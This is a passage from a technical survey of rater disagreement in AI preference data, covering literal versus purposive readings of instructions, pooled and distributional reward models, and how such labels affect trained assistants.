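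Four newer and smaller models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, also followed the human averages closely. Across different prompts and answer scales, the lowest correlation with the human verdicts was 0.78 and the median was 0.91.

Repeated answers from the same model varied much less than answers from different people. On the seven-point scale, the standard deviation of the human answers to a given case averaged 1.16 points, against 0.57 to 0.70 for repeated answers from one model. The difference was statistically significant for two of the four models. Nunes and colleagues had already tuned each model's randomness setting to match the human spread as closely as possible, yet some models still gave the same answer to some cases every time. A developer who replaced five human raters with five runs of one model might get roughly the right average verdict but miss most of the disagreement,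 although different models can still produce conflicting readings of a rule.

More deliberation had made people more literal, but it did not have that effect on the models. In the experiment with the newest models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, most gave text and purpose about the same weight at every level of reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 5 became somewhat less literal as its effort increased.

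*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) is more skeptical, and it tested older models. GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and two others matched human judgments on 30 published moral scenarios. But when small wording changes altered a scenario's meaning, people's ratings shifted while the models' ratings barely changed, especially those of the two GPT models. For example, people thought it unethical to set traps for stray cats but ethical to set them for rats. The rule scenarios also depended on small details, such as whether a dog was unruly or well trained, and the models responded to those. The results may differ because the models were older or because this paper tested moral judgments rather than rules.

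### Disagreement in real preference data

People who rate AI responses mostly see ordinary requests, and they disagree about those for all kinds of reasons. They seldom see a scenario designed to make an instruction's wording conflict with its purpose.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair of responses as divergent if raters disagreed about which one was better, unless all the verdicts were ties or slight preferences. For HelpSteer2, where responses are scored separately, they treated a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. By this definition, raters diverged on about 39% of MultiPref's 10,000 pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's 12,000.

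In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who trained on it was missing some of the most contested cases. Zhang and colleagues put them back for their analysis.

Small panels also miss some conflicts. If a population splits 60/40 over a pair, four randomly chosen raters will all agree about 16% of the time, and three will all agree 28% of the time. If only a tenth of the population holds the minority view, four raters will all agree about two-thirds of the time.

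To find out why raters disagreed, the researchers read 100 divergent pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of them then coded 50 further pairs from each dataset to see whether they would assign the same causes. They agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. (Kappa is a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.) The categories and their shares of the divergent pairs are:

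| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification: each response fits a different valid interpretation | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity: how much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format: lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity: how much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety: whether a request is too harmful to answer | 16% | 0% |
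| Capabilities: whether the model can do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including made-up facts | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because one pair can have several causes. For example, a response that interprets the request differently is often longer too, and the coders could mark both. Errors figured in only 14% and 24% of the divergent pairs, which weakens the case for discarding minority votes as mistakes. This also matters for reward models trained on majority labels, because Zhang and colleagues found that these models favor one response almost as decisively in divergent pairs as in agreed ones.

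Their example of an underspecified task is the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response began by introducing itself as a robust and scalable PostgreSQL server. The other agreed to pretend, displayed the program's command prompt and asked what to do next. Neither response ignores the wording. A user who wanted to practice database commands would need the second, while one who wanted a playful monologue would prefer the first. A rater could call the second response purposive, since people who write such prompts often want a simulated terminal, but could just as well call it literal, since a database server doesn't introduce itself.

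Multiplying the rates suggests that competing interpretations occur in about 8% of all pairs in MultiPref (20% of 39%) and about 5% in HelpSteer2 (22% of 24%). The 20% and 22% come from small samples. With 100 coded pairs, a measured 20% is compatible with a true share from about 13% to 29%, which would put the MultiPref estimate between 5% and 11%.

Literal–purposive splits can make up only part of this 5% to 8% because, as the database example shows, a request can have two valid interpretations that don't differ in whether they follow its words or its aim. A short request may leave out a detail that matters, such as the audience for an essay. Because the causes of disagreement overlap, some raters may also have noticed both interpretations, accepted either, and chosen the response with better formatting. Coders who see that two responses interpret a prompt differently can't tell whether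 that is why the raters disagreed.

The ceiling depends on whether the coders put every such split in the right category. Zhang and colleagues list the prompt "!! Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??" under "capabilities". One response stated that the expression was impossible to evaluate, and the other suggested what the user might mean. That looks a lot like a split between a literal reading and a purposive one. The category is small, so moving all of it would raise the ceiling by less than two percentage points. Verbosity is a bigger worry. If some raters penalized long replies because the prompt asked for short ones, the coders may have recorded a disagreement about the instruction as a difference of taste.

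### When raters can accept more than one response

A comparison shows which response a rater prefers but not whether the rater would also have accepted the other one. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, collected this information from 20 Malaysian participants. For each prompt, participants saw three responses, judged separately whether each was acceptable, and briefly explained why in writing. Three people judged the responses to each of 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work, which made 963 ratings in all.

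*Hidden Consensus* opens with the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, and in 1963 it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Someone who takes the question to be about the end of colonial rule in Malaya would answer 1957, but a strict reading of the country's name could support 1963. If a developer keeps only the more popular answer, the reward model's training data contains no sign that the other was also valid.

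For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by a majority of the three raters. Keeping only the most accepted response would have misrepresented the support for the others. Response C, in the third position, came first for only 14 prompts, compared with 57 for A and 36 for B. Yet C had majority support for 73 prompts, compared with 79 for A and 80 for B. Responses tied for most accepted in 44 prompts, so the tie-breaking rule decided many of these wins.

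The 79% mainly reflects how readily participants accepted responses, and it doesn't establish that different readings lay behind the different responses. Participants marked 625 of the 963 ratings (65%) "acceptable". If each rating had been an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported responses. A stricter test gives a similar result: 21.5% of prompts had two or more responses that all three raters accepted, against about 18% expected from independent draws.

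The raters' written reasons are better evidence. One prompt was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three raters accepted a response with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations, because they thought it offered realistic options. Chua and colleagues chose topics they expected Malaysians to disagree about, and they don't offer their results as an estimate for Malaysia or for AI users in general.

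Their objection to forced choice holds even if generous raters account for most of the 79%. Forced choice can produce the same 60/40 split whether each group would reject the other's favorite reply or most people would accept either one. Training on the majority's choice does real harm only in the first case, and asking raters which replies are acceptable would distinguish the two. It might also reveal a hedged reply that everyone accepts but nobody ranks first, which a vote between two opposed readings can never select.

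### Changing the format changes the disagreement

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested whether the rating format affects which items raters disagree about. Thirty-three graduate students judged pairs of responses to 720 prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, using two formats at different times. In one format, they scored each response on its own, from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw the two responses side by side, chose the better one or neither, and indicated how much better it was. Two students judged each item, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

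Overall agreement was similar in both formats, with a kappa of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for comparisons, but the students disagreed about mostly different items. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous when the two verdicts differed by at least three points, which was true of about 10% of the scores and 13% of the comparisons. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the correlation between how much the students disagreed on an item in one format and in the other was 0.2. Hardly any items were ambiguous in every format.

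The students were also inconsistent with themselves. The preference implied by a student's separate scores matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time. In 28% of cases, the student showed a preference in one format but not the other, and in the remaining 12%, the preference reversed. Two different students who compared the same pair directly agreed 59% of the time, so changing the format altered a student's verdict about as often as asking a different student did.

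Some of this is probably plain inconsistency. The students used each format only once, so the study can't show how often they would have contradicted themselves using the same format twice. Still, the result complicates the choice between averaged ratings and pooled comparisons. The mathematical results describe what each method does with fixed opinions. If the format also influences those opinions, a developer who switches from comparisons to scores changes both the combination rule and the disagreements themselves.

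### Judging a violation and choosing a response

The rule experiments show more clearly than the datasets that people read the same words differently. The experimenters wrote cases where a rule's wording and purpose conflict, told participants the purpose, and varied little else. When 62% of people call the new shoes a violation and 38% don't, the most natural explanation is that they read the rule differently.

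But those participants judged whether a person had broken a rule, whereas raters judge which AI response is better. A rater could agree that the 300-word reply breaks the operator's limit and still prefer it because the customer needs all nine steps. So the share of raters who would choose the literal reply could be well below 62%, or higher if people expect stricter obedience from software than from houseguests. Raters also usually have to guess the operator's purpose, so two purposive raters may disagree about it. The experiments largely prevent this by stating the purpose.

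The preference datasets contain judgments from working raters, on requests that mostly came from real users. But they don't record how the raters read each request, so the researchers had to infer the causes of disagreement from the prompts and responses. The requests are also mainly open-ended ones from ordinary conversations, so they provide little evidence about standing instructions from operators. A rule such as "Keep every reply under 50 words" applies to every question a customer might ask, including ones the operator didn't anticipate, so there are many more cases where its wording could conflict with its purpose.

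On this evidence, splits between literal and purposive readings probably affect a small share of ordinary preference data, at most about one pair in twelve if the coders' categories are right. But when wording and purpose do conflict, the minority is large, between 22% and 48% in the rule experiments. Developers could measure these splits directly by asking raters which reading they applied, but the experiment on blame suggests that asking might change how raters read the instruction.

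## Experiments on reward models: majority labels, pooled labels and distributions

In theory, a reward model trained on pooled labels reflects how evenly the raters split, while one trained on majority labels does not. Experiments on real preference data support the prediction about majority labels, but pooled labels help much less than the theory suggests.

### Scores on agreed and contested pairs

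Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets whose disagreements they had sorted by cause. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, and trained one version on majority labels and another on pooled labels. They then scored 500 held-out response pairs from each dataset and recorded the Bradley–Terry win probability of the response each model preferred.

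| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, pooled labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, pooled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Agreed tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Divergent | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Strongly divergent | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

In an agreed preference, no rater rejected the majority's choice. In an agreed tie, most raters called the responses equal. In a strongly divergent pair, some raters significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other.

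With majority labels, the MultiPref model was slightly more confident about divergent pairs than about agreed ones. Pooling made it less confident, cutting the typical reward gap between the two responses in a divergent pair from about 1.4 points to 0.7, but the gap on agreed pairs shrank almost as much. With four raters per pair, an ideal fit would give 75% for a 3–1 vote, 50% for a 2–2 vote and close to 100% for a unanimous one. The trained model gave about 66% for both agreed and divergent pairs. On HelpSteer2, agreed and divergent pairs differed by four percentage points with pooled labels, compared with three with majority labels.

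Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the size of the gap could identify strongly divergent pairs, treating a small gap as a sign of disagreement. They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen divergent pair as more divergent than a randomly chosen agreed pair. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

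Every single-score model fell between 0.40 and 0.49. Pooling moved the result from 0.46 to 0.44 on MultiPref and from 0.48 to 0.49 on HelpSteer2. Two larger ready-made reward models did no better on MultiPref: a 27-billion-parameter model from Skywork got 0.49, and Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron got 0.40. Values below 0.5 mean that the gaps were, if anything, wider on contested pairs. A developer could not tell from any of these models' scores which instructions had divided the raters.

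### Why pooling changes so little

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues generally for training on the full distribution of raters' labels because, when raters systematically disagree, their combined votes estimate the correct target far better than any single vote. Why, then, did these reward models learn so little about disagreement from pooled labels?

One possibility is the format of the labels. A developer can enter a 3–2 vote as five separate examples, as Zhang and colleagues did, or as one example with a soft label of 0.6. In Bradley–Terry training, the two losses differ only by a constant factor, so they have the same best fit. Training might still reach that fit more easily with one format than the other.

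Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tested this on image classifiers using CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labeled by many people. One classifier learned from soft labels. Another learned from a single vote per photograph, redrawn from the raters' votes for each pass through the data. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove that these two methods have the same expected objective, and the two performed almost identically in the experiment. Soft labels had a log loss of 0.510 against the raters' full distribution of labels, and sampled votes had 0.505 (lower is better). Majority labels did much worse, at 0.728.

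Pooling can work very well, and when there are plenty of votes, it hardly matters whether the model is trained on soft labels or separate votes. With only five votes per photograph, separate votes did slightly better, scoring 0.560 against 0.586 for soft labels. Zhang and colleagues had used separate votes, so the format can't explain their result.

The same figures weaken another explanation, that panels of four raters are too small. Five votes per photograph gave a lower loss than majority labels based on all the votes, although the two results come from separate sets of runs. But photographs may be an easy case. People disagree about a blurry animal because it is blurry, and a classifier can detect the blur in the image. Given the instruction "Keep every reply under 50 words", a reward model has to infer from the text alone that people would interpret the rule differently.

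Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also found that sampled votes worked worse the longer the classifier kept the same draw. The loss rose from 0.503 with a new draw on every pass to 0.669 when each draw lasted 50 passes. Preference datasets with one rater per pair are similar, since the model trains on the same vote on every pass and can memorize it.

Experiments with soft labels on MultiPref itself are equally discouraging. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, repeating each experiment 30 times. The baseline used one sampled vote per pair. Replacing that vote with a soft label, the raters' mean preference, raised accuracy on held-out MultiPref pairs by 0.3 percentage points and lowered it on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 0.4. Neither change was statistically significant. Stopping the baseline after two passes through the data instead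 of three raised held-out accuracy from 70.9% to 74.2%, about ten times the effect of the soft labels. The small effect of soft labels isn't too surprising, because training on a vote sampled from the raters already has the same expected objective.

The votes still contain useful information. Kaufmann and colleagues' method ranks pairs within small groups by how much the raters agreed, then trains the model to give wider gaps to the pairs with more agreement. With the ordinary loss, the model has to learn which gaps should be wider from individual votes. Their method raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points over the baseline. They measured accuracy but didn't test whether the resulting gaps identify divergent pairs.

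Pooling makes reward models less overconfident overall. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared soft and majority labels using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Soft labels produced smaller gaps and, when the model was trained on MultiPref, lowered the average squared error of its predicted probabilities from 0.295 to 0.236 on PPE-P, a benchmark of preference judgments. But the majority-label model was more accurate on another benchmark, RewardBench, at 75.9% against 71.7%.

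Text classifiers show a similar pattern. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, 2026) trained models to sort social media posts into hateful, offensive and normal, using three raters' labels per post. With either majority or soft labels, accuracy was about 80% on posts that the raters agreed about and 58% on disputed ones. On posts at the boundary between hateful and offensive, models trained on soft labels were less confident when they made mistakes, with an average confidence of 0.65 compared with 0.71 for majority labels. Accuracy was measured against the majority label, and a different panel might easily have produced another majority on a disputed post, so no classifier could match the label every time.

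From the table, I would guess that Zhang and colleagues got this result because the gap between a reward model's scores for two responses depends mostly on how different the responses look, though they didn't test this. In every column, the gap is smallest for agreed ties and larger for strongly divergent pairs than for divergent pairs in general. Raters divide sharply over responses that differ in obvious ways, such as length, and a reward model learns to score those same features. In the 50-word case, one reply is about six times as long as the other. If raters across the dataset tend to prefer complete answers, the model will score the long reply clearly higher, however the raters divided over this instruction.

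Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried to supply the missing information with synthetic votes. They first asked three people to estimate how ten users would split on each of 150 pairs of responses. An ordinary reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had a single correct answer and at 0.57 when it had several. They then had a language model judge each training pair ten times, and trained the reward model to put a wider gap between the two responses' scores where the ten verdicts agreed. The correlation on prompts with several correct answers rose to 0.63, a small gain on 106 pairs. Ten verdicts from one model also probably understate human disagreement, as Nunes and colleagues found for rule violations.

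### Predicting a spread of scores

A distributional reward model predicts a spread of scores for each response. The more limited Bradley–Terry model treats a response's value to a rater as its score plus random noise, with the same spread of noise for every response. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* proves that Bradley–Terry is a special case of a more general probabilistic model. A model that lets the spread vary can represent a response that divides people.

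Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced this approach for language models in 2023 as distributional preference learning, in two forms. The mean-and-variance form works as follows:

1. The model reads a prompt and a response and outputs two numbers, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Together they describe a bell curve of possible scores.
2. To compare responses A and B, it subtracts one curve from the other. The difference is also a bell curve, with mean μ(A) − μ(B) and variance σ(A)² + σ(B)².
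3. The predicted chance that A wins is the share of this curve above zero.
4. Training makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

If a rater chose A, the loss is

−log Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A large σ lets the model predict a close vote even when the means are far apart.

The categorical form replaces the bell curve with a fixed set of evenly spaced score levels and a probability for each. The chance that A beats B is the chance that A's level is higher, plus half the chance that the levels are equal. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the rater's choice.

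This form fits the running example exactly. Suppose the purposive reply has a 60% chance of scoring 5 and a 40% chance of scoring 1, the literal reply has the reverse odds, and the hedge always scores 4. The purposive reply then outscores the literal one with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and ties with probability 0.48. Counting ties as half a win, it wins 0.36 + 0.24 = 60% of the time. The purposive reply also beats the hedge 60% of the time, as does the hedge against the literal reply. The closest fit from an ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave 57% and 63%.

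The bell curve does less well. Because it is symmetric, a response that wins more than half its comparisons with another must have the higher mean. The purposive reply therefore gets a higher mean than the hedge, even if raters' actual scores average 3.4 for it and 4 for the hedge.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both forms on HH-RLHF, which combines two kinds of data. For half the comparisons, raters chose the more helpful response, and for the other half, the less harmful one. The model never learns which standard a rater applied. To measure the effect, the researchers computed how much of the variation in scores the visible text explains:

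r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of σ²)

An r² of 1 would mean that hidden factors make no difference. The mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 on the harmlessness data alone, but only 0.53 on the mixture. For the categorical model, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing two standards therefore clearly affected the predicted spread, although the model had no information that there were two.

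A split between literal and purposive readings is also hidden context, but it would be harder to detect this way. In HH-RLHF, the standards differed across half the dataset, whereas competing interpretations affect perhaps one pair in twelve in ordinary preference data, so they probably wouldn't change r² much. The measure also doesn't identify the hidden factor, and the single-standard results show that some variation remains unexplained even when everyone has the same instructions.

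### Detecting contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues adapted the mean-and-variance form to use more of the raters' judgments, because the original loss ignores ties and treats slight and significant preferences alike. In their version, a difference of less than 0.5 between two scores counts as a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The model predicts the probability of each verdict and is trained to match the share of raters who gave it. The two scores can also be correlated during training, because a rater who finds two responses similar will probably score them alike.

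For HelpSteer2, they also trained a categorical model to predict the share of raters who would give a response each score from 1 to 5. They measured how divisive a response is by multiplying the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5. The purposive reply in the running example would get 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25, and a hedge that everyone rates 3 would get 0.

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
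|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, pooled labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, original loss | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, new loss | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Categorical | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The new loss kept the accuracy of a single-score model and detected disagreement better than chance, but 0.65 is a modest result. If the detector's readings followed bell curves of equal width for contested and agreed pairs, a cutoff that caught half the contested pairs would also flag about 29% of the agreed ones. If 15% of pairs were contested, roughly three out of four flagged pairs would be false alarms.

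### What comparisons leave undetermined

Predicting a distribution doesn't change what can be learned from comparisons. In the categorical example, the hedge could score 2, 3 or 4 without changing any predicted vote.

Fang and colleagues prove a related result for the mean-and-variance form. Adding the same constant to every mean leaves all the predicted votes unchanged, and so does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. A model with means of 1 and 2 and standard deviations of 1 therefore predicts the same votes as one with means of 10 and 20 and standard deviations of 10.

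Neither change affects which response to a prompt ranks first, but they can cause problems when a developer compares prompts. Raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so in principle each prompt could have its own scale. A standard deviation of 2 on one instruction and 1 on another therefore needn't mean that the first is more contested. Zhang and colleagues' cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.5 points help fix the scale, because multiplying all the scores would change how many verdicts count as ties.

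Fang and colleagues' solution is to add anchor labels, which record whether a response's quality exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. In effect, they sort responses into bad, normal and good. Suppose the thresholds are 2 and 4, and a response exceeds the first with probability 76% and the second with probability 38%. On a standard bell curve, those shares correspond to z₁ = 0.71 and z₂ = −0.31. Two equations then determine the two unknowns:

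σ = (4 − 2) / (z₁ − z₂) = 1.96

μ = 2 + σ × z₁ = 3.4

These happen to be the mean and standard deviation of the purposive reply's ratings. But those ratings are all 5s and 1s, so the same 60% of raters put the reply above both thresholds. That makes z₁ and z₂ equal, so the formula for σ divides by zero. The repair works if opinions follow a bell curve, but a split between two readings violates that assumption almost as badly as possible.

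Fang and colleagues took the anchor labels from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges. With MultiPref as training data, adding anchor labels raised accuracy on RewardBench from 73.2% for the plain mean-and-variance model to between 78.4% and 82.1%. It also weakened the strong correlation between the predicted means and standard deviations. Some of the gain may come simply from the information about response quality in the judges' scores. Each response's anchor labels came from a single judge's score, so they contain no direct information about how human raters disagree over that response.

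Comparisons also leave open who disagrees with whom. The votes in the running example could also come from a different population:

- 40% rank them purposive, hedged, literal.
- 20% rank them hedged, purposive, literal.
- 20% rank them literal, purposive, hedged.
- 20% rank them literal, hedged, purposive.

All three pairwise votes still come out 60–40, yet a fifth of these raters like the hedge best. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that infinitely many mixtures of raters can produce the same pairwise shares. They therefore train several reward models that split on each pair in the same proportions as the raters, without trying to recover the real groups. This keeps each model's ranking consistent across responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that identifying the real groups requires raters to rank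 three or more responses.

### Can a model recover two peaks?

A bell curve with a mean of 3.4 peaks at 3.4, a score that no rater in the example gave, while the true distribution has peaks at 1 and 5. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model whose predicted distribution can take any shape. It uses diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. The model starts with a random number and refines it in several steps into a score, guided by the prompt and response. Repeating this 32 times with different starting numbers gives 32 scores, which together serve as the predicted distribution.

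The researchers compared these spreads with the individual ratings in HelpSteer2. Raters' helpfulness scores for a response differed by at least two points in 43% of cases, and 24% of responses received both low and high scores. The model's predictions had several separate peaks for

- 37.6% of responses on which the ratings differed by at most one point,
- 55.5% of those on which they differed by two or more, and
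- 63.2% of those that received both low and high scores.

Predictions with several peaks become more common as disagreement grows, but they don't reliably show whether raters disagreed about a particular response. Weighting these rates by each group's share of responses shows that nearly half of the predictions with several peaks are for responses that raters almost agreed about. The model also fails to predict several peaks for more than a third of the polarized responses.

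Wang and colleagues also measured how far the predictions were from the actual ratings. For helpfulness, the diffusion model was closer on all three measures than a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every response. For correctness, the diffusion model was closer on one measure and the baseline was closer on the other two.

One argument against categorical models is that the width of their score levels limits them. This matters little for ratings on a five-point scale, where a categorical model can assign 60% probability to 5 and 40% to 1. Learning to predict from text which responses will divide people is a harder problem, whichever design the model uses.

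### From a distribution to a response

Even with perfect distributions, the developer needs a rule that turns each one into a single number to choose which reply the assistant should give. Suppose that in the 50-word case everyone gives the hedge a 3 and the 200-word midpoint a 2, while the committed replies get 5s and 1s as before. The developer could rank replies by their mean rating, or by the mean minus some multiple of the standard deviation, which penalizes replies that divide people.

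| Reply | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus half the standard deviation | Mean minus the full standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purposive | 3.40 | 1.96 | 2.42 | 1.44 |
| Hedged | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Literal | 2.60 | 1.96 | 1.62 | 0.64 |
| Midpoint | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The purposive reply ranks first by mean. The hedge ranks first if half a standard deviation is subtracted from the mean, or any amount above about a fifth of a standard deviation. This penalty works rather like a supermajority requirement. At half a standard deviation, the purposive reply beats the hedge only if at least about 73% of raters support it.

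Penalizing disagreement can also favor a midpoint. If the assistant never writes a hedge, subtracting the full standard deviation ranks the midpoint first, because raters all agree that it is poor. The result depends on whether the candidates include a compromise that people like.

A penalty could also lead a model trained only on comparisons to favor a hedge that everyone dislikes, because comparisons don't measure how much raters like it. Avoiding this requires ratings, anchor labels or other information about how good each response is.

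The best evidence for penalizing disagreement comes from a safety test by Siththaranjan and colleagues. They used jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful help, each with one safe and one harmful response. A standard reward model trained on the mixed HH-RLHF data ranked the harmful response higher for 25% of the prompts. The categorical model did so for 32% when it ranked responses by their means, and for 13% when it ranked them by the bottom 1% of each distribution. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts stayed at 66%.

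Ranking by the bottom 1% effectively rules out a response that badly violates any one standard. That is sensible when the standard is avoiding harm, but harder to justify for a word limit, because a small minority of raters, including careless ones, could rule out a response that nearly everyone else prefers.

For ordinary requests, the gains are smaller or harder to interpret. When Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each response's score before choosing the best of several, accuracy rose by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. Fang and colleagues also got better selections by using lower parts of the distribution, but they judged quality with another single-score reward model, so the result doesn't show that the selected responses satisfied more people.

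A developer can also use the distribution to decide which items need different treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divisive items from training or handling them separately. In Wang and colleagues' tests, setting aside the most uncertain 30% of decisions raised accuracy on the rest by 4.6 to 7.3 percentage points on one benchmark. But if the contested items include most cases where an instruction's wording and purpose conflict, removing them from training leaves the assistant with no direct training on those cases, and its behavior in them will depend on what it learned from easier ones.

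Flagging an item for a person to review avoids that loss. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend it for disputed posts, and a developer could do the same with instructions, asking the operator what the 50-word limit was for. But a reviewer looking for conflicting readings would have to sort through many other kinds of dispute that the detector flagged. Zhang and colleagues used their categorical model to pick the 50 most divisive prompts from WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Of these, 21 involved disagreement over whether to refuse and only 8 involved an underspecified task.

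## Training experiments: how the resulting models behave

Training on pooled labels did little to make reward models reflect how raters had split. How a developer combines ratings could still affect the assistant, because training can amplify small differences in scores. Several teams have trained models on conflicting ratings or ambiguous requests, but they measured toxicity, variety, accuracy or willingness to ask questions, so their results are only indirect evidence of which reading of an instruction an assistant follows.

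### Five ways to handle the same disagreements

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated how strongly they agreed, on a five-point scale, that each of five responses was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful, threatening or hostile to a group. This produced 5,475 ratings of 1,761 responses, about three per response. Raters disagreed at least slightly on 85% of the responses.

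The researchers built five training sets from these ratings and used each to train seven open models with DPO. The models had 1 to 14 billion parameters, and all were "uncensored" versions, so there was plenty of toxicity to remove. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' replies from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic). The table shows the average change relative to the same models before DPO, with label counts estimated from the totals above.

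| What the training set kept | Labels (approximate) | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating (pooled labels) | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| The mean rating, rounded to the nearest point | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| The most common rating (majority label) | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, which majority voting throws away.

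The amount of data probably explains part of the gap. Using one rater's verdict per response gives, on average, the same training target as using all the verdicts, so the first and fourth rows differ mainly in the number of ratings used in training. The unanimous set was even smaller, about a twentieth of the full set, and had the weakest effect.

Ties may explain why averaging beat majority voting; dataset size can't, since both methods kept one label per response. With about three raters and five options, there is often no most common rating, because two raters who disagree always tie and three can pick three different options. The researchers broke ties at random, so many of their "majority" labels were one person's opinion. That would also explain why majority voting barely beat using a single rater. When five raters choose between two replies to the customer, a tie is impossible, so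 averaging might have less of an advantage.

Rating toxicity also differs from interpreting an instruction because one end of the scale is clearly better. Suppose two raters give a response a 1 for toxicity and a third gives it a 5. The majority label is 1, which ignores the third rater's objection, while the rounded average is 2. Methods that keep some of the minority's objections can therefore make a model more cautious, which improves its toxicity score. With the 50-word limit, each group objects to the other's preferred reply, so giving objections more weight doesn't favor either reading.

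A smaller comparison also mixes the effect of disagreement with that of extra data. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026), in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 366 multiple-choice questions about Indonesian values, each answered by five citizens. Accuracy was 65.1% with majority labels and 68.9% with every vote kept as a separate example, which gave the model five times as many examples. Adding copies of the examples with the answer options in a different order raised accuracy again, to 71.5%, although the copies contained no new information about disagreement. Some of that gain may come from the model learning to ignore the order of the options.

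One random label per item can also work well. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) trained models to predict which of two chatbot replies people would find more engaging, using three raters per pair. It reports that the models performed well on pairs with unanimous ratings, whether trained on all the conflicting labels or on one random label per pair. The paper cautions that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement among raters.

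### Reducing overcommitment to the majority

Slocum and colleagues also tested their remedy for amplified majorities, which gives closeness to the starting model and variety separate weights. The usual penalty combines the two:

penalty = β × (cross-entropy − entropy)

Cross-entropy is high when the assistant writes replies that the starting model would rarely write. Entropy measures how varied the assistant's replies are. The Soft Preference Learning method keeps β as the weight on cross-entropy and gives entropy its own weight, α.

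In the ideal case, this raises each reply's probability under ordinary training to the power β/α and rescales the results to add up to 1. If β is 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to give either of two replies, ordinary training turns a 60/40 split among raters into a 98/2 split in the model's replies. The split is 88/12 when α is twice β and 69/31 when α is five times β.

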